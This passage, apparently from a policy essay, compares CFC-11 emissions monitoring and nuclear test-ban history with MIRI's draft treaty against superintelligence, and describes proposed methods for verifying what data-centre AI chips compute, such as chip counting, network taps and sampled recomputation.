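Hawaii is too far from Asia for scientists to trace the gas to a particular province. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When a plume rich in CFC-11 arrived, they used weather data to work out where the air had been. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces and amounted to about 7,000 tonnes a year.

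This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because large parts of the world, including much of western China, are not upwind of a suitable station.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

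| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the problem | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018, while emissions were high | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The rise and fall are more certain than the overlapping ranges in the world column suggest. Much of the ± 10 comes from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, and an error in that survival time would move every year's estimate in the same direction. NOAA puts the fall to 2019 at 17 ± 7 for the world and 10 ± 3 for eastern China.

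### Raids, and a sharp fall

Atmospheric measurements could trace emissions to provinces but not to individual factories. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group in London, published evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Company executives described this as common practice throughout the industry, according to the EIA's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*.

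Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reports that China's environment ministry denied any regulatory vacuum. But the ministry reacted quickly, sending its own inspectors to foam makers and asking local authorities to carry out "self-checks" (Reuters, 2018). Those local authorities had much the same reasons to protect factories as the cities that had under-reported their smog.

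Inspectors found surprisingly little CFC-11. The Chinese embassy in London said that an investigation of 19 foam businesses had detected it at one and not at 12, with six still under investigation (Environmental Investigation Agency, *Illegal CFC-11 production*). China's delegate told a treaty meeting that inspectors had seized 30 tonnes in August raids in Liaoning and Henan provinces (Climate Home News, *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*). China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that the authorities had seized and destroyed 84 tons of CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, and that the ministry had since checked 1,172 companies.

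The thirty tonnes seized were less than half a per cent of the extra gas that eastern China was releasing each year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because inspectors can seize only what is in the warehouse that day, and a small plant can make far more over a year. Even so, anyone relying only on the inspection results would have concluded that the problem was minor.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year, to about the level before 2013. They thought enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. The drop came before the pandemic, so the pandemic could not have caused it.

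It is less clear how much the scientists' discovery contributed to the decline. Makers of CFC-11 start from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another banned gas, CFC-12, at the same time. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production there was already declining in 2017 or 2018. The discovery became public only in May 2018. China was also closing polluting factories for other reasons in those years, and may have closed some illegal producers in the process. The publicity probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

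### What the atmosphere could not reveal

The measurements gave a good estimate of how much CFC-11 had escaped but a poor one of how much people had made. Most of the new gas probably went into foam, where it will stay trapped for years. The 2021 study therefore estimates that secret production from 2013 to 2018 averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. This production may have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in foam and equipment worldwide.

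Scientists also cannot always tell a violation from a lawful use. The Montreal Protocol lets companies use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material for other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports emissions of 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year, based on about 12,000 air samples from two sites in the region. Some of that may come from illegal production and some from leaks at legal factories. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* deals with a similar exemption for CFCs used up in making other chemicals. Scientists have to estimate how much these permitted uses should release before they can call an emission unexpected.

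### Why measurement worked

In both cases the hidden activity produced something instruments could detect, and the people hiding it could not control every instrument. Chinese city officials could edit their own reports and sometimes block a sampler, but they could not alter satellite readings. Illegal CFC-11 producers could not influence a laboratory in South Korea. The foreign stations did not need China's consent, which makes them closer to national technical means than to inspection.

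Someone with power over the polluters also had to act on the results. By 2014 smog had angered many Chinese people, and the premier had declared "war" on pollution. In the CFC-11 case, there is no sign that the national government had ordered the production or gained much from it. Foam makers wanted the gas because it was cheap, while China risked its reputation and possibly money. Climate Home News reported that the treaty's parties had extended their review to the fund that helps developing countries switch to safer chemicals, which made financial penalties possible.

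Measuring pollution may not be enough to hold anyone to account when the government itself has something to hide. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from used nuclear fuel. Scientists used the measurements to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses such fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident at Mayak, other countries could not make it open the plant, and nobody was ever held to account.

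### Where the comparison with AI fails

A large data centre gives off heat that an infrared satellite may be able to detect. Ten thousand H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling, and almost all of that power turns into heat. But the data centre would give off the same heat whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

CFC-11 was unusually convenient to monitor because it has no natural source and, by 2012, almost nobody could lawfully make it. A rise in emissions was therefore suspicious. By contrast, most large computations will remain lawful under any likely AI treaty, so a rise in data centres' electricity use would usually mean only that more people were using AI.

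CFC-11 also spreads around the world, so a few stations can detect emissions from a factory that nobody knew existed. Heat from a data centre fades into the background within a short distance, so someone has to be looking in the right place to detect it. CFC-11 lasts for decades, which gave scientists time to repeat their measurements and rule out other explanations. They published their finding more than five years after the extra emissions began. A forbidden training run might last only three months and would leave nothing in the air to measure once it ended.

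Greenstone and colleagues' design would transfer more easily. A treaty body could switch data centres from self-reported electricity use to automatic meters on different dates, and look for a jump in the figures at each switch. If reported use rose by a third overnight while the grid operator's records stayed flat, the old reports had almost certainly been false. The treaty body would need evidence from the chips or the network to find out what the extra electricity had been used for.

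## MIRI's draft treaty and whether states would accept inspection

A treaty on computation would need people and instruments inside data centres, unlike a treaty on smog, which can be measured from outside a factory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in detail what that might involve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their 15-article draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and they describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

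### Two countries in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council could act only when both agreed. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review training runs and update the technical rules. Either country could veto the body's decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Other states could join the treaty, but the United States and China would decide whether to give them a seat on the council.

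A separate version of the treaty shares power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence by two of MIRI's leaders. It sets up a council of 15 members that takes most decisions by majority and always includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote, which would make the treaty easier to enforce but would probably make both countries less willing to sign it.

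### What the draft would restrict

The November draft sets its limits by the amount of computation:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical AI |
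| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

The ban in MIRI's draft treaty begins at a tenth of the computation at which ControlAI's plan would require a licence. DeepSeek V3 used more than three times as much computation as MIRI would allow, but would not have needed a licence under ControlAI's plan.

The draft also requires every party to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties must house these clusters in declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Parties must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

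The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect that finding all the clusters of 16 to 100 H100s would take two years. An honest government could therefore breach the treaty by missing the deadline, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was slow or hiding something.

The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty could not normally buy the chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would object to treating Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the existing agreement with the United States and the IAEA under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections.

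Inspectors and instruments inside the declared facilities would check what the chips were computing. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

### What sixteen chips could do

A group of exactly 16 H100s would escape registration. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and the developer achieves half of that in practice, together they perform:

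16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At this speed, reaching 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about four years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here.

The 16-chip limit is therefore much more useful for enforcing the ban than for enforcing the approval rule. Few developers would spend two to four years training a model large enough to break the ban, but anyone with 16 unregistered chips could pass the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP within weeks without telling the inspectors.

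Such a run would also cost only about $11,000 to $17,000, since it would take about 5,600 chip-hours at the slower speed and chips commonly rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. Many universities and start-ups can afford that, so the two governments might have to approve a very large number of harmless projects. The book version would make this easier by letting a developer go ahead if the inspectorate did not respond within 30 days.

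### How falling compute needs weaken the thresholds

If better training methods improve efficiency by a factor of r every year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C ÷ rᵗ after t years.

Researchers disagree about r. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two to six. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. About 30 models had passed that level by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

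| Yearly improvement | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a threshold that never changed would fail long before the decades that MIRI has in mind.

The lower estimates may not be independent of each other. Scher and colleagues take their figure from a 2024 study, and the safety report also relies on a study from that year, probably the same one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, placing 179 models on a single scale of ability based on their scores in 38 standard tests. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Some models are better at coding and others at interpreting images, so any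 single rate depends partly on which tests researchers include.

There is also some evidence that a cap would hold up better than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs, so a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP might gain less each year than one whose runs kept growing. But this result relies on extrapolation, and a future improvement might help small runs just as much.

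Under the draft, the technical body could test how capable models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP have become, and propose a lower threshold. It would therefore not have to settle this disagreement in advance.

Lowering the limit on unregistered clusters would be harder. If compute needs fell by a factor of three each year, keeping the same level of assurance would mean registering clusters of about five H100s after one year and single chips after about two and a half. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but those below 100 may be quite difficult. They also don't want governments to monitor people's home computers, though this would eventually become necessary if methods kept improving.

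### Limits on research, and who would enforce them

The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as controlled, meaning governments must monitor the research, or banned, meaning nobody may study, fund, teach or publish it. Research on a particular use, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal if it does not advance AI in general. This line would be hard to draw because a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot.

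National authorities would do much of the work under the treaty. They would have to find and register chip clusters, watch for people assembling new ones, report training runs and stop illegal ones. For research, each party must "create or empower" an agency with three tasks:

- It keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and tells them what the rules forbid.
- It punishes violations severely enough to deter others.
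- It sets up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries that they make by accident.

The draft does not require this agency to be independent. It has no rules on who appoints the agency's head, how a government may dismiss them, or whether a minister may give them orders. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, one of the models Scher and colleagues cite, is part of the Department of Energy. China and the United States could both comply while keeping the agency under government control, as they could with a nuclear accounting office.

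The draft also doesn't require other countries to test how competent the agency is. This matters less for chips, which foreign inspectors would count anyway, than for research, which leaves much less physical evidence. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But the researcher's own government may sit in on the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and a scientist on a secret state project would be unlikely to mention it with an official from that state in the room. The confidential channels for whistleblowers, with a promise of asylum for them and their families, look more useful.

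### MIRI's replies to objections

Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it in this case because a treaty that limits only computation would still let developers improve AI through better methods. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery like it could make a treaty's computation threshold obsolete with almost no warning.

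This is a good argument that a long halt would need research limits, but it doesn't show that they would work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. A government might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of them could pursue a new approach on ordinary computers. Barnett adds that tracking researchers would achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

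In the United States, a ban on teaching or publishing certain mathematics would also face a First Amendment challenge, and a treaty could not override the Constitution. A similar dispute arose in 1979, when the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can declare privately produced nuclear ideas secret from the start.

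Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it requires them to centralise computing and track scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already carry out extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research.

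Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon will find this less convincing, because they would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a danger that might never arrive. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and more transparency, but mostly leave each country to add them. An independent court or regulator would be valuable here even if foreign inspectors did not need one, because it might stop the government from using the research rules against its critics.

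### The test-ban talks of 1958–1963

The United States and the Soviet Union spent five years arguing about how much inspection a ban on nuclear tests would need. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that a worldwide network of monitoring stations, backed by some visits to suspicious sites, could verify compliance with a ban on all but the smallest tests. Formal negotiations began that October.

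The scientific agreement soon weakened. New American data suggested that many more earthquakes would look like underground explosions than the scientists had thought. In 1959 American physicists worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for AI negotiators, Daley (2026) points out that this method was real but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and how much a cheat would lose if caught.

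By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had indicated that about three would be enough, but the Americans denied this. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year could have guaranteed detection of a secret test. In a hypothetical year with 70 unexplained tremors recorded in the Soviet Union, five of them secret tests, inspectors who chose three tremors at random would have about a 20 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site. Seven visits would raise the chance to about 42 per cent. Inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley calls both numbers political judgements rather than technical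 ones.

The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect largely from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and both countries went on to conduct hundreds of them.

This history partly supports the suggestion in MIRI's summary that an alarming crisis or near miss might make governments act quickly. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped to produce the 1963 treaty. Both sides gave some ground on inspections in the months after the crisis, but they could not agree on how many to allow. An AI treaty negotiated after a crisis could similarly cover only large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave out research, small clusters and military sites.

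### When proof of compliance reveals secrets

Daley summarises a more general explanation for why such talks fail, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the country could exploit in a crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would reassure one side is no more than the other can safely allow. If one side needs ten visits to a base to confirm compliance, and the other thinks that more than four would reveal how to attack it, no number of visits will satisfy both.

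The problem is less severe when forbidden equipment is easy to recognise and separate from everything else. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Satellites can count silos, but a fermentation tank may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn a company's trade secrets. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but its chips, like the tank, have many uses.

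Inspectors checking a training run might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. Daley warns that this information would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data, including old data they have stored. A country that fears this will share less, and its rival will then become more suspicious and ask for more.

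Such fears have been justified before. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so each would receive the exact locations of the other's registered clusters. The secrets in the training code might matter less, because developers could use only approved methods and no more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For sensitive sites, including military ones, the draft allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

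Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, and letting that country check what the inspectors collected. He admits nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. He also thinks the two sides should test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI negotiators could not wait that long.

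Whether governments would accept so much exposure depends largely on what they think superintelligence would do. The country in the lead has little reason to open its laboratories if it expects superintelligence to give its owner a lasting military advantage. If governments expect it to kill everyone, they see nothing to gain by winning the race. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, describes the treaty as a defensive coalition and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. But even allies in such coalitions keep secrets, as the United States did when it tried to hide its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union while the two countries fought Nazi Germany together.

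MIRI also suggests the two countries could start with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. Daley considers a similar agreement, under which developers would declare large runs and accept monitoring but face no limit on the size of those runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is a modest move in this direction.

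### Why challenge inspections may go unused

If intelligence or a whistleblower points to a secret data centre, a party to MIRI's draft treaty can ask for a challenge inspection. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These measures could stop anyone from driving away with chips, but not from erasing files. Each country has to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

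The council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when a member of the council is the suspect. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious flaw in a treaty whose main purpose is to reassure these two countries about each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. The book version of MIRI's treaty requires a majority in favour, so a suspect could not block an inspection alone.

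Even with better voting rules, countries might not request inspections. No country requested a challenge inspection in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even after international investigators found that Syria had used sarin against its own people in 2017. An accusation can damage relations with the suspect and its allies, reveal intelligence sources, and embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. The violator of an AI treaty might be a great power, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari conclude in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that countries tend not to use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron.

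A 2026 proposal from a workshop at Uppsala University would let data trigger inspections automatically. A global network would collect information on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. If a site registered for 10,000 chips began to use enough power for 20,000, inspectors would visit without any government having to accuse another.

They base this partly on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties do the inspecting themselves 95 per cent of the time. International inspectorates are about ten times as common in treaties with many members, and they use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. A permanent network would therefore suit a treaty with many members, but it has less precedent in a treaty between two rivals.

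An automatic trigger would also produce false alarms. Suppose the network checked 2,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged one check in 1,000. It would raise about 104 false alarms a year, while MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Someone would have to choose which alarms to follow up, and governments would try to influence that choice. They would also argue over how sensitive the trigger should be, as Washington and Moscow argued over whether to allow three visits or seven. Automatic triggers would still be an improvement, because a government that wanted to ignore an alarm would have to explain why.

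### Stopping a breach after finding it

Under the draft, a country that suspects a violation first asks the other party to explain. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Although these deadlines are short for diplomacy, a large data centre could far exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before they passed. Using the assumptions in the draft, 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in less than three hours. In the five days allowed for an answer, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 40 times the limit. Even 10,000 H100s would cross it in a little over a day. So at a declared site, someone would have to notice a forbidden run while it was happening and be able to stop it. The draft mentions chips that the council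 could switch off remotely, but only as one possible method.

Once a dangerous model exists, stopping its use is much harder. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that promised to delete a model could not prove that it had kept no copies. Daley says that if inspectors discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, their findings come too late to serve as a warning.

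If other measures fail, the draft allows "Protective Actions", up to cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, against any state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. A country can act without the council's approval, though the council reviews the action afterwards. The country must try to avoid harming civilians, explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat has ended. Scher and colleagues think governments would act this way whatever a treaty said, and that writing it down makes the threat clearer and easier to limit. They cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not agree that a data centre counts as one.

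Such threats might work against a small country with few allies, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and can veto any action by the UN Security Council. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American intelligence had detected the violation, but Russia denied it and kept the missile. After five years without finding a way to reverse the violation, the United States left the treaty in 2019.

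A party to MIRI's treaty may leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it must cooperate with inspectors and either hand over all its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal rules they could find in earlier treaties. A country would have to give up a large part of its AI industry to regain the freedom to build one. If the United States or China decided that the treaty threatened its survival, it would probably ignore this requirement.

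Warning would still have some value. If China learned that the United States was leaving, it could bargain, prepare its defences or restart its programme. But restarting would bring back the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options left out of the draft. Each side could install a switch that could permanently disable the other's data centres. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. States could build important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. All of these would make withdrawal more damaging to the state that withdrew, but they would require a government to accept that a rival or a host country could shut down its AI systems during a war. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would avoid that problem and might force a defector to spend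 a decade or more rebuilding. But everyone would lose the use of today's AI, which the draft tries to preserve.

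## How AI chips and computations could be checked

MIRI's draft treaty assumes that inspectors and instruments can determine what a declared data centre's chips have been computing. Engineers have designed most of the steps on paper, but were still testing the components in 2026.

Like the treaty proposals, these designs focus on computing power. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the amount developers use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

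Suppose a company registers a data centre with 10,000 H100s and declares that they only run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. A foreign government wants to know whether the company is secretly training a new model there. The check would have five steps:

| Step | Evidence it yields | Who controls the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Their number, type and location match the register | Inspectors install cameras; the company keeps the chips |
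| Guard against tampering | Nobody has moved a cable, opened a device or added a transmitter | Both sides inspect the simplest parts |
| Record the traffic | A fingerprint of everything that entered or left | The foreign government supplies the recording devices; the company keeps the data |
| Recompute a sample | The declared work really produces the recorded output | Each side has its own computers, and so does a third party |
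| Compare with the declaration | The declared work accounts for the chips' time | Both sides receive the same short result |

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting AI chips almost immediately. They would visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. MIRI compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors would only need to open a random sample of servers, as nuclear inspectors do with containers. They could compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, and give each sampled chip a timed calculation that a cheaper chip with a copied label would fail.

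A chip could also report its location. It would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest away it could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the message being sent is at most about 500 km away. The company would avoid repeated visits and reveal only the chip's general area. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

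### Guarding against tampering

Both governments have a motive to tamper with the monitoring devices. The company's government might bypass them, and the foreign government might use them to steal the company's models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya that MIRI published in June 2026, assumes that both governments have the best hackers in the world.

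Neither side could prove that the other's electronics were harmless. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no parts and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

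In Cankaya's design, both sides need to trust only parts that contain no electronics. One example is an optical splitter, which copies the light in one glass fibre into two so that both sides receive the same signal. Inspectors can check the splitter under a microscope. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor who entered the building and check for moved cables and unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers.

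Some hidden signals would still get out. Cankaya thinks it is much easier to limit them to roughly a thousand bits a second than to stop them completely. At that rate, a company would need about 250 years to smuggle out a secretly trained model with a trillion parameters of eight bits each. But a 4,000-character description of a new training method would take only half a minute. Any room where foreign computers handle the company's data therefore needs much stricter protection. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

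### Recording the traffic

The foreign government places a device called a network tap on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The tap turns each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The company keeps the data, and the foreign government receives only the hashes, which nobody can turn back into the data.

An optical splitter also lets the company see everything the tap sends. The company can calculate the same hashes from its own copy of the data to check that the tap is not leaking anything else. The company's equipment then re-sends the signal, which removes any information hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light.

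The hashes commit the company to its records before it knows what inspectors will ask about. If inspectors choose a hash six months later, the company has to produce the data that match it, and it can't make up new data with the same hash.

Network taps are an ordinary technology. Germany's stock exchange operator, for example, used 60 devices to capture and time-stamp its trading traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the site's price. But a treaty would need taps that neither side could corrupt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which several processors check the same hashes, and none of them has to be trusted by both sides.

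This method suits inference because most of the questions and answers are text. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap its internal network.

Limiting the traffic could replace some of the recording. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections between them but a very slow connection to everything else. To train a large model together, several such groups would have to keep exchanging updates. One full update to a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters is a terabyte. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. Customers' text would still get through easily, and the company would not have to show anyone its code. But developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the treaty would have to lower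 the limit as these methods improved.

### Recomputing a sample

The foreign government next picks some hashes at random and asks what work they represent. The company sends the data into a sealed room in its own building, which contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the company's side, one by the foreign government and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the calculation. Fast commercial chips do the heavy computation, but they don't receive the company's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot simply copy it. Nothing leaves the room except a short verdict, which is released only if the clusters agree.

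If 3,000 random checks found no false records, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the records were false. Nuclear inspectors use the same sampling arithmetic. Cankaya assumes that a check always detects a false record. If all recorded tasks are the same size, 0.1 per cent of them is about as much work as ten of the data centre's 10,000 chips could do.

Inspectors also have to check for work the company never recorded. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 6.9 million of them, the chips could have performed about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in the other 300,000, running at 40 per cent of peak speed. Over three such months, the undeclared work could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft.

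The company might say these chips were idle. Inspectors could test this by filling the chips' memory with random data and asking for parts of it back, because a full memory has no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Cankaya would require the company to log the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. The sealed room's computers could then reproduce the rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model.

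Others would accept less exact evidence. One commenter in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, an online discussion of the draft, argues that an early system only has to raise a warning, not prove what every calculation was. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes measuring how well a permitted calculation predicts each output. Better predictions leave less room for hidden results in the output. The recomputation could use the company's computers in an enclosure that the foreign government controls, or the government's computers in an enclosure that the company controls.

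Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it, but they are slow. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day.

If those chips checked a fleet of 200,000 chips that handled 17 billion requests a day, a day without failed checks would show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers were false. That could still be almost five million false answers. Each proof would take more computation for larger models, and nobody has yet solved the problem of making proofs that reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

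### When the results don't match

A company that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If it produces the data but recomputing the work gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters in the sealed room get different results, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Cankaya expects a full system to check millions of pieces of work a day. If it made three million checks a day and a harmless fault affected one in a million, it would raise about three false alarms. A cheat could blame a real violation on one of these faults. But a government that treated every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the treaty. A hostile device could also leak information one bit at a time by failing on purpose.

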